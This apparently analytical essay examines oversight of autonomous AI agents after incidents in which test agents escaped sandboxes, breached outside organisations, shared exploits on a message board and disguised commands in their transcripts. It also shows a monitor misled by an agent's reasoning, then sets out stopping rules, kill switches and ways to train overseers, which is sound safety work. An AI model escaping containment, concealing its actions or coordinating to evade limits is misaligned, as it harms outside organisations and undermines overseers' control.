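Anthropic's long delays occurred because nobody recognised the breaches in its transcripts of the runs while the agents were working. AISI had the same problem for three days. Reading a log months later can explain an incident, but by then it is too late to stop it. Software can do much of the monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

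OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the break-in, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. On 27 June, they correctly described what the agents were doing. But they seem to have missed how much more agents can do when they share discoveries. METR found that agents on the later message board reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

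The equivalent at the logistics firm would be an analyst who finds ordering agents leaving notes for one another in the stock records. The analyst checks the day's orders, sees nothing wrong and closes the alert. A month later, another analyst finds an agent using a colleague's login and has no way of knowing the two discoveries are connected.

OpenAI notes that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It plans to set triggers for escalation, including unauthorised communication between agents or runs. That trigger would have helped in May, because the team could have reported what it saw without first working out what it meant.

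People can also misunderstand an incident after it is over, even with the whole log. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the internet was real. In the most worrying case, making it clearer that the setting was real had little effect on the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have used the model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

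Software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads agents' reasoning after a run, and it would have missed that incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

The record of an agent's actions can be misleading too. METR found that agents disguised some of the commands they ran in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

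Failures to act are harder to identify. The decision on 27 June looks like one, since the responders knew that agents had found a way into the network, but they may have thought the danger was small. On 19 July, OpenAI must have spent some of the five and a half hours working out what the alert meant, but it does not say how much. It probably also lacked a fast way to stop the tests, since it was still developing tools to find and halt them across the company when it published its report. AISI took an hour, but it had 122 runs to deal with, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

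Acting also includes warning the people affected. Three days after identifying the July incidents, Anthropic told its evaluation partner and began notifying the three breached organisations, but it took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. The police called the overall delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The tip did no known damage, but an organisation that has lost credentials needs to know at once so it can replace them.

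### Do incidents in tests apply elsewhere?

These incidents may not show how agents behave in ordinary use, because most of the agents were working in unusual conditions. Their developers had switched off filters that normally block hacking, the agents had been told to attack something, and some of their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI has never seen a model solve. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents.

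These are strong reasons not to use the incidents to estimate how often agents will misbehave in an ordinary business. The rate varied even between tests, from 8% of AISI's runs to about 0.004% of the runs in Anthropic's first review. The logistics firm's agents have no instructions to hack anything, and the firm would presumably leave the filters on.

The objection applies less to what the incidents show about people. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have security teams, detailed logs and staff who understand these models better than almost any customer. If they can overlook a breach for days or months, a firm with fewer specialists could too. However, these organizations' staff expected the tests to be contained and may have watched them less closely than a firm would watch agents that spend its money.

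Some incidents happened outside hacking tests. The police tip came from ordinary tasks on web pages, and in one of the October cases an Anthropic researcher was using a model for internal work. The coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 was also working for a user. These cases were simpler than the attack on Hugging Face, but they are closer to what most overseers will face.

### The risk of hindsight

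Unlike readers of OpenAI's timeline, the on-call staff on 27 June did not know which alert mattered. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were followed by no incident. If there were hundreds, letting the test run may have been a reasonable policy with one terrible result. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A fairer judgment uses only what the staff knew at the time. Suppose one such alert in 100 came from a serious breach, and stopping the run would prevent the harm. Stopping every time would be worthwhile if a breach did more than 99 times as much harm as a needless stop. A needless stop delays a test, while a breach can reach other companies' systems, so the case for stopping is fairly strong even at those odds. By the time the on-call staff gave their advice, a serious breach was also more likely than it would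 be after an unexplained alert, because responders had already established that agents were using the store as a route into the network.

Other criticisms do not depend on hindsight. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. Both would have been problems even if the agents had never accessed Hugging Face.

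Hindsight also makes the new safeguards look more effective. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new measures blocked all the October cases in tests. These results are encouraging, but the companies already knew what to look for, and neither result shows how many harmless runs the safeguards would interrupt. People must also still decide how to respond to a page. Responders received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the test kept running.

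## Which decisions fall to people, and who should take them?

When an overseer notices a possible breach, people have to choose a response, often before they know what went wrong. The strategic decisions about an agent usually arise in this order:

1. how much autonomy to grant it
2. whether an anomaly is an incident, meaning a problem too big to settle by correcting one run
3. whether to watch, restrict, isolate or stop the agent
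4. how widely to stop
5. whom to tell
6. when to restart.

The order can change. The logistics firm, for example, may need to warn a supplier before anyone knows whether there has been an incident.

### How much autonomy to grant

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggest basing this decision more on the agent's surroundings than on the model. Researchers don't yet understand well which abilities and tendencies lead a model to escape control, but an organisation can choose the model's job (the deployment context), what it can reach (its affordances) and what it may do there (its permissions).

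A web browser and a payment card are affordances that would let the firm's agents buy from anyone. Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action an affordance makes possible, removing what the task doesn't need and limiting the rest through permissions. The firm might let its agents pay only approved suppliers. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems could talk poorly informed users into granting them more access, which is a good reason not to let the planner who works with an agent raise its spending limit alone.

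How much autonomy a system has also affects which decisions people can make later. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay on military AI, describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the system analyses data and a person makes each decision. At the fourth, the system chooses and carries out actions within a defined mission, and people exercise their authority mainly when they design and authorise it. The firm's ordering agents are roughly at the fourth level, so the executive who sets their approval limit has more influence over most orders than the analyst who reads the logs. Annett and Giordano want compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds, and more human involvement where the risk is high. Their essay presents no data, but its point that people exercise authority mainly in advance follows from how agents work.

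### Whether an anomaly is an incident

An analyst needs to know when a problem is big enough to pass on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety frameworks. It recommends that AI developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them in regular exercises.

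Stix and colleagues offer a scale for such events, partly to stop people crying wolf over minor ones. They place each event on two axes: its severity, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
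- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The upper limit of a deviation is roughly the economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national. Even a loss of millions of dollars at the logistics firm would be a deviation, so an analyst can't use the three degrees to decide when to wake the incident lead. The two axes are more useful. A duplicate order that the supplier will cancel scores low on both. An agent that has copied the firm's payment credentials to an outside server may not have cost the firm anything yet, but the harm will be hard to interrupt, so the analyst should escalate at once.

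### A rule for when to stop

Suppose an analyst finds several orders that look like pieces of one larger order. They could be a coincidence, or they could mean that agents across the firm have started to get round the approval limit. The incident lead considers suspending all the ordering agents for a day. Four quantities matter:

- C, the cost of stopping, is $50,000 in overtime and late deliveries.
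- H, the harm if the agents really are evading the limit, is $5 million in unwanted stock.
- e, the share of that harm that stopping would avert, is 0.8, because suppliers have already accepted some orders.
- p is the chance that the harm is coming.

If the agents keep running, the firm loses pH on average. If it stops them, it loses C for certain and still suffers the harm it was too late to avert, which averages p(1 − e)H. Stopping is cheaper when C + p(1 − e)H is less than pH, which simplifies to:

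p > C ÷ (eH)

For the firm, the threshold is $50,000 ÷ (0.8 × $5 million), or 1.25%, so it should stop the agents even if there is only a 1 in 80 chance that something is badly wrong. At exactly those odds, 79 of every 80 stops would be unnecessary. If executives treat those 79 as mistakes, their staff will soon hesitate to make the necessary stop too.

Suppose the firm could choose a milder response, requiring a planner's approval for every order above $500, which would cost $5,000 a day and avert half the harm. This restriction is worth imposing once p passes 0.2%. Below that, the firm should keep watching. Having this option also raises the threshold for a full stop to 3%, because the extra harm a stop averts must be worth the extra $45,000 it costs. Isolating the agents would cost about as much as stopping them, since an ordering agent without connections can't order anything.

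### The value of waiting

The rule treats the choice as final, but people can often learn more before they commit themselves. Suppose p is 2%, and half an hour of investigation would show for certain whether the agents are evading the limit. Suppose also that each half-hour of delay reduces the share of harm that a stop can avert by 10 percentage points, and that pausing the agents for half an hour costs $1,000. The average costs are then:

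| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Let the agents run | $100,000 |
| Stop them for a day | $70,000 |
| Restrict them for a day | $55,000 |
| Investigate while they run, then stop them if necessary | $31,000 |
| Pause them to investigate, then keep them stopped if necessary | $22,000 |

A short pause is the cheapest option because it limits the harm while people find out whether a longer stop is necessary. Real investigations are less reliable than the one in this example. If the investigation missed 30% of real problems but raised no false alarms, the average cost of pausing first would rise to about $46,000, still the lowest of the five options.

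Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts, staff investigate before they pause anything. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour. Investigating first makes sense if pausing is expensive or leaves work in a dangerous state. Otherwise, the pause should come first.

OpenAI's rule requires staff to justify continuing rather than stopping, which is its most useful feature. If the on-call staff had applied it to the alert of 27 June, they would have had to show that the alert was false before letting the test continue. The logistics firm's threshold has a similar effect, because the incident lead would need to be almost 99% sure that nothing was wrong before leaving the agents alone.

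### Delay, doubtful estimates and essential services

Delay can make stopping look less worthwhile even as the situation gets worse. After two hours, a stop at the firm would avert only 40% of the harm, and the threshold for stopping would double to 2.5%, so an incident lead who was unsure at first would need stronger evidence to act. But if the agents are still placing orders, the total harm may be growing, which lowers the threshold. The incident lead has to update both the total harm and the share of it that a stop would avert, but may update only one of them under pressure.

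The estimates may be poor. A firm that has never had a major breach can't say whether the chance of one is 0.5% or 3%, and those figures lead to different decisions. Precision matters less when the chance is close to the threshold. At 1.5%, stopping saves only $10,000 on average over letting the agents run, so a wrong choice there costs little. Estimates that are far too low cause the expensive mistakes.

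People may also underestimate the harm by thinking of a typical case. Suppose nine breaches in ten would cost $1 million and the tenth would cost $41 million. The average is still $5 million and the threshold still 1.25%, but someone who pictured the typical breach would set the threshold at 6.25%. If the worst case would bankrupt the firm, even the average understates the harm.

The rule also assumes that stopping the agents would do less harm than a breach. If the firm's agents supplied hospitals, and a day without the agents would do $5 million of harm, the threshold would be 125%. The firm then shouldn't stop the agents even if it were certain of a breach. It would have to limit the stop to orders that don't affect hospitals, or find another way to supply the hospitals.

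In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers only catastrophic incidents and proposes three classes of response, graded by severity. For an AI system that is deliberately resisting control, the mildest class includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. In the most extreme class, authorities would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

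Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines and backup power before any such incident. Leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can withstand it. The same argument applies to a single company. If the logistics firm's planners kept in practice and could place urgent orders by hand, the cost of a day's stop might fall from $50,000 to $10,000. The threshold would then fall to 0.25%, so the firm could reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

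### How widely to stop, and whom to tell

Agents that share a model, instructions or software are likely to share a fault, so evidence against one is evidence against the others. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each research workload to decide whether it could safely resume. A significant number were still paused on 18 August.

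Stopping many systems at once and then releasing them one at a time delays some harmless work, but people don't have to work out in the first hour exactly which systems are affected. The firm could suspend every ordering agent that uses the same instructions and leave the rerouting agents running, unless they share credentials with the ordering agents.

Telling outsiders early is fair to them and can also reduce the harm. If a phone call persuaded suppliers to cancel more orders before loading their lorries, raising the share of harm averted from 80% to 90%, it would save the firm $500,000 in a real breach. AI companies have sometimes been far slower to tell outsiders. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, a government agency, that OpenAI agents had breached a health statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands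 of AI security*.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour by the company's models. Publishing lessons helps researchers, but an organisation whose systems an agent has entered also needs a direct warning. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting. They also recommend disclosure channels and protection for AI company employees who raise concerns.

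### When to restart

Gruetzemacher divides the response to an incident into containment, which stops the immediate harm, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. If people lift containment before neutralising the threat, they are back where they started. OpenAI did something like this on a small scale in July. It repaired its package store and resumed tests, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

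OpenAI's later pauses had more demanding conditions. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. This was the first time it had paused part of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems and to extend its monitoring. Afterwards, it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended.

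OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training bypassed its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had added safeguards and improved alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). Training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

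The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that slowing down should mean taking long enough to meet a safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Toner's approach is sounder, because a delay improves safety only if someone uses the time to fix something. But it works only if the standard is specific, because an outsider could not check whether a company is "confident", and a company under commercial pressure may become confident quickly.

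Ideally, the person who decides to restart should not be the one whose project is waiting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to staff use to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear when either group has to be involved.

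### Should an analyst be able to stop the agents?

The September incident shows how a run can continue when nobody is sure who should act. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The software should then have stopped the run automatically but did not. The run continued for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI said the failure had led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

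Someone who expects software to stop every dangerous run may think a run is safe because it hasn't been stopped. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether the reviewer had the authority to stop the run. A clear instruction that the reviewer must stop any dangerous run the software missed would have corrected that expectation and established the reviewer's authority.

Stopping the system can do serious damage, and an analyst may know little about the effects on customers or other departments, so there is a case for requiring an executive's approval. But approval takes time. If the logistics firm's analyst needed an hour to reach an executive, the delay would add $1 million to the harm in a real breach. At a 2% chance of a breach, the delay costs $20,000 on average, while a needless half-hour pause costs $1,000.

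Letting analysts stop agents without limit would also be expensive. If they paused every ordering agent after each of the monitor's 204 daily alerts, the pauses would cost about $204,000 a day. The firm could let an analyst pause any single run immediately, and pause all the ordering agents for half an hour if several runs show the same problem. The incident lead could extend the pause to a day, and an executive would have to approve anything longer. An executive would also have to approve a restart after a serious incident, because by then there is time to consult others and a mistaken restart could repeat the harm.

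Under this arrangement, the people closest to the evidence make the most urgent decisions, and those who can judge the wider effects make the most consequential ones. It still depends on the analyst being willing to act. Managers can help by judging a stop on what the analyst knew at the time, and by saying that they expect many stops to prove unnecessary.

### Fixed triggers or judgement?

An organisation can decide in advance that certain evidence will trigger a stop, or leave the decision to someone's judgement at the time. Fixed triggers are quick and harder to argue with when money is at stake, but a person can take account of circumstances nobody foresaw.

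Gruetzemacher would use both, for different kinds of catastrophe. When control fails by accident, for example because many agents interact too quickly for people to follow, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that are ready in advance and quick to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. When an AI system is deliberately resisting control, he recommends a series of increasingly strong measures that people authorise one by one, since an intelligent opponent will adapt to each.

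The distinction is useful for planning but hard to apply in the first minutes of an incident. The logistics firm's split orders could come from a badly worded instruction or from agents deliberately evading a limit, and the log may look the same either way. Waiting for authorisation would also give a resisting system more time. In either case, it makes sense to pause the system automatically for a few minutes and have people decide on anything more drastic.

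OpenAI's experience shows how uncertain even a fixed trigger can be. According to Fortune, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. Requiring action on serious doubt is sensible, since waiting for proof would defeat the trigger's purpose. But on 18 August OpenAI described its two-week pause as already over, so the pause had probably begun before 7 August, and the trigger therefore cannot fully explain it.

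A company can also change its triggers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, when such risks were theoretical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models showed certain capabilities, but weakened that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Updating an outdated trigger can be reasonable, but a commitment that a company can revise just when it becomes hard to keep offers little more protection than the company's judgement.

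### OpenAI's central halt system

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that halts jobs in 35 seconds. Each job has its own identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. A person or an automated monitor can stop the job by withdrawing that permission.

The stop doesn't rely on the job's own code. As Raj explains, researchers write that code in many ways and change it often, so OpenAI considers it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The job's other software may keep running after the stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. A program that an agent had already started could presumably continue, so overseers would still have to check what it left behind.

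Control Room deals with the mechanical part of the September failure, but it can't prevent another disagreement about whether to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35-second shutdown begins only when a person or a system gives the order. Letting the monitor give the order removes the delay caused by disagreement in the clearest cases, but the monitor's false alarms then interrupt work directly. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop, so outsiders can't judge whether it has set the right threshold.

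### Anthropic's delay and the case for outside authority

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve security and alignment, and no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

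People disagree about how much the six-week delay achieves. Amodei calls it substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now bring roughly as much progress as twelve weeks did then. But the delay applies to one stage of one model's development, and Anthropic released two other models on 9 November.

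Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The post also points out that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as the post concedes, so the delay is more likely to be real. Whether it makes the next model safer depends on what Anthropic does with the time, and Anthropic has yet to report the results.

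Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how the company would recognise this. Amodei also accepts that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, and wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

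A company's own judgement about when to stop may not be enough, partly because the company pays the whole cost of a stop while others may bear much of the harm from continuing. Under the stopping rule, if the logistics firm would bear only $1 million of a $5 million harm, it would have a financial reason to stop only when the chance of harm was above 6.25%, five times the proper threshold. Competition makes the problem worse by raising the cost of stopping. OpenAI describes its pause as a competitive sacrifice made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and proposes common standards so that more careful companies aren't at a disadvantage.

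An outside authority could take all of the harm into account, but it would know less about the system than the company's staff and would usually act more slowly. It is therefore better suited to deciding how much autonomy to allow and when a company may restart the system than to stopping a run that is already going wrong.

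## How can overseers be trained and kept in practice?

An analyst at the logistics firm might have good reason to suspend every ordering agent only once or twice a year, too rarely to learn the job by doing it. The firm can give its analysts artificial practice, and it can change the job so that it takes less skill. Most methods for either come from aviation, process control and nuclear power, and researchers have tried only some of them with AI agents.

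### Practice with planted failures

People who have only seen automation work correctly have little reason to check it. Failure-exposure training makes the automation fail during practice, so that trainees learn to check it before they encounter a real failure.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this training with a simple warning. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly.

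In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first miss. The training therefore helps most with the first failure, which is valuable if that failure could do serious damage, such as emptying a bank account.

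However, the students learned only a narrow lesson. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, whichever training they had received. A fifth of those students had checked all the readings needed to recognize the error. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check the system more when the aid reported no fault. An analyst at the logistics firm would therefore need practice with several kinds of failure, such as a missed alert, an alert that gives the wrong cause, and an agent's report of work it never did.

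The experiment had only 23 usable participants, all of them new to the system. The closest test with AI agents is the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people fixed more hidden defects after feedback on their earlier solutions. Everyone received that feedback, so without a control group its effect can't be separated from that of practice. Participants' confidence on those tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Given how quickly their caution seemed to fade, one day of training a year is unlikely to be enough.

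### Test threats in live work

Airports test screeners with fake threats during real work. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the introduction of Threat Image Projection at US checkpoints. The software adds pictures of guns and other weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and records how the screener responds. It also tells screeners straight away whether they caught the fake threat. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that real work seldom provides.

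The logistics firm could do the same with alerts. Adding 18 invented breaches a day to the monitor's 204 alerts would raise the share of alerts that show a breach from 2.2% to about 10%, and would add an hour and a half of reading. The software would have to reveal each invented breach as soon as the analyst made a decision about it, before anyone paused real agents because of it. Analysts would probably also raise more false alarms, as Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers did.

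The planted breaches would also measure how well analysts detect real ones, but slowly. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results before judging anyone, and using a large set of images representative of real threats. If four analysts shared the firm's planted alerts, each would see about 22 in a working week. An analyst who detects 70% of breaches in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% that week. After four weeks, the likely range for their pooled score would narrow to about 60% to 80%.

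AI companies have done little to measure their own reviewers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found no published test of the people who review what AI monitors flag, although Apollo Research, where they work, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors with planted failures. They propose planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting how many go undetected by the monitors and reviewers combined. Suppose the logistics firm planted 100 flaws, its monitor flagged 90, and its analysts recognised 63 of those. The firm would then know that 37% of such flaws get through, which it could not learn from the monitor's score or the analysts' score alone.

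Pistillo and colleagues point out that US clinical laboratories already have to process, alongside real patients' samples, test samples whose known results are withheld from them. They also warn that such tests probably overstate everyday performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors in agents' work, and giving overseers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge staff. Planted tests are well established in airports, but their use with overseers of AI agents is still a proposal.

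### What routine drills leave out

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a hostile missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the crew was fully trained. But Patriot training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and it did not focus on recognising false alarms.

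John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, later studied the shootdowns. He concluded that crews had trusted the automation uncritically and that training based on rote drills had not prepared them to judge when it was wrong. If the system is right in every drill, a crew that always agrees with it will score as well as a crew that checks, and will probably be faster.

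Some of these problems remained in 2019, when Drzymala and colleagues found that Patriot training still treated operating the system mainly as following procedures. Evaluators often scored results, such as whether the crew destroyed the incoming missile, so the researchers recommended separate measures for supervisory skills. Crews also had little chance to practise vigilance, because shifts of 12 to 24 hours watching the system typically occur only during deployment.

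If every alert in the logistics firm's training showed a real breach, its analysts would learn only to press pause, and the firm would repeat the mistake. Its exercises should include false alarms and wrong explanations, and trainers should score the evidence an analyst looked for as well as the final decision.

### An "agent manual" for autonomous aircraft

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and reject good behaviour because it is surprising. Search (2026) describes this problem from experience in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, an article on the military affairs website War on the Rocks. Search, a test pilot, was the first US Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed aircraft built to fly alongside fighters. On one early flight, an AI agent had to hold a set height and speed inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search sent it onto a planned heading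 to avoid a possible collision.

That response suits a test flight, but in combat an agent's unexpected manoeuvre may be better than the pilot's own solution. Search argues that existing manuals don't teach operators to tell whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken", and proposes an "agent manual" that covers many types of aircraft.

Under the manual, a task's risk rating would depend on how hard the task is for the agent. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot barely notices, but an agent trained on rectangular areas may behave unpredictably. Operators would compare the day's conditions with those in the agent's training and consult a map of its reliability on different tasks, based on simulator runs. The rating would also rise when the agent needed more commands than its operator had time to give.

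At the logistics firm, an order from a new supplier with an odd invoice format might be easy for a planner but risky for an agent. A manual that included this information would help an analyst choose which runs to read. In signal detection terms, only telling operators to expect surprises would raise their threshold for intervening, so they would miss more real faults. A good reliability map could help them tell faults from clever solutions. Search acknowledges that the probabilities will be hard to calculate. It bases its proposal for the manual on flight tests and reports no trial of the manual itself.

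### Examinations and manual practice

Nuclear power has one of the most demanding systems for keeping overseers competent. To get a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a reactor operator must pass a written examination and an operating test, part of which is on a simulator of the plant's control room. Operators then take another operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep the licence active, they must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls.

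Simulators let operators rehearse accidents they may never face, and regular examinations reveal skills that have faded. But it is hard to tell how much this training and testing contributes to safety, because the nuclear industry changed its training, procedures and control rooms at around the same time after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

An AI agent is easier to simulate than a reactor in one respect, because the logistics firm could run the same agent on copied data with fictional suppliers and start each exercise from a saved point in a run that went wrong. However, the agent might behave differently each time, so examiners would need recorded runs to compare analysts fairly. This kind of licensing comes from nuclear power and has not yet been tested with overseers of AI agents.

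Overseers can also lose the skill they need to do the agent's work or judge it, and manual practice addresses this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If the firm's planners placed 50 orders a day by hand, at ten minutes each, the work would take about one person's working day. The planners would remember what a normal order looks like, and could keep urgent deliveries moving if someone stopped the agents. Endsley and Kiris found that people stay more aware when they keep more control, which gives the suggestion some indirect support. Their finding doesn't show how much practice is enough, and Mitchell and colleagues offer no trial with AI agents.

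### Fewer points to check

Training has limits, so it makes sense to reduce what the job requires of overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that people make decisions at defined points in an agent's work instead of approving every action.

*When Should Users Check?* presents a model that schedules a user's checks on an AI agent to minimise the total time a task is likely to take. Each check takes time, but the later a user finds an error, the more work there is to redo. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30 and the user looks only at the end, 26 steps may need repeating, while a check at step 10 would reduce that to six. In an experiment with 48 people, the model's checks cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The model minimises time, though, so a firm that wanted to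 prevent harm would have to add checks before irreversible actions.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites with 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision was organised around a plan, but plan-based supervision did not help people as much in correcting problematic actions once they were visible. Agreeing on a plan seems to do more to prevent problematic actions than to prepare the overseer to respond to them.

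The amount of review needed also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An organisation that planned its staffing from accuracy scores alone would therefore misjudge how many reviewers one of them needs.

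### Limits on agents and on time

Limiting how many agents each person oversees leaves them time to understand each one. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that about two-thirds of the individual and organisational users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex never had two agents working at once. Within OpenAI, 28.6% of users had managed five or more at some point. These figures don't show how many agents a person can supervise well.

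The right number depends on the task. Search could land only one drone at a time with a joystick, but thinks one person could manage hundreds on fixed patrols. A limit based on quiet periods will also fail in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 alerts and reviewers kept to the roughly 50 a week that people at Anthropic examine, the backlog would take years to clear. Reviewers would surely work faster in a crisis, but a firm still needs to know how much faster. The idea of a numerical limit for AI agents is still borrowed from other kinds of supervision.

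Rotation limits how long one person keeps watch. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union lets airport screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer threats after ten minutes. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated.

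Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and enforced breaks for overseers of agents, but haven't tested either measure. A 20-minute limit could be harmful if each new analyst needed half an hour to understand what the agents were doing. The firm could instead move analysts between reading alerts and placing orders by hand, with enough overlap for a handover. This would rest their attention and keep up their knowledge of the business.

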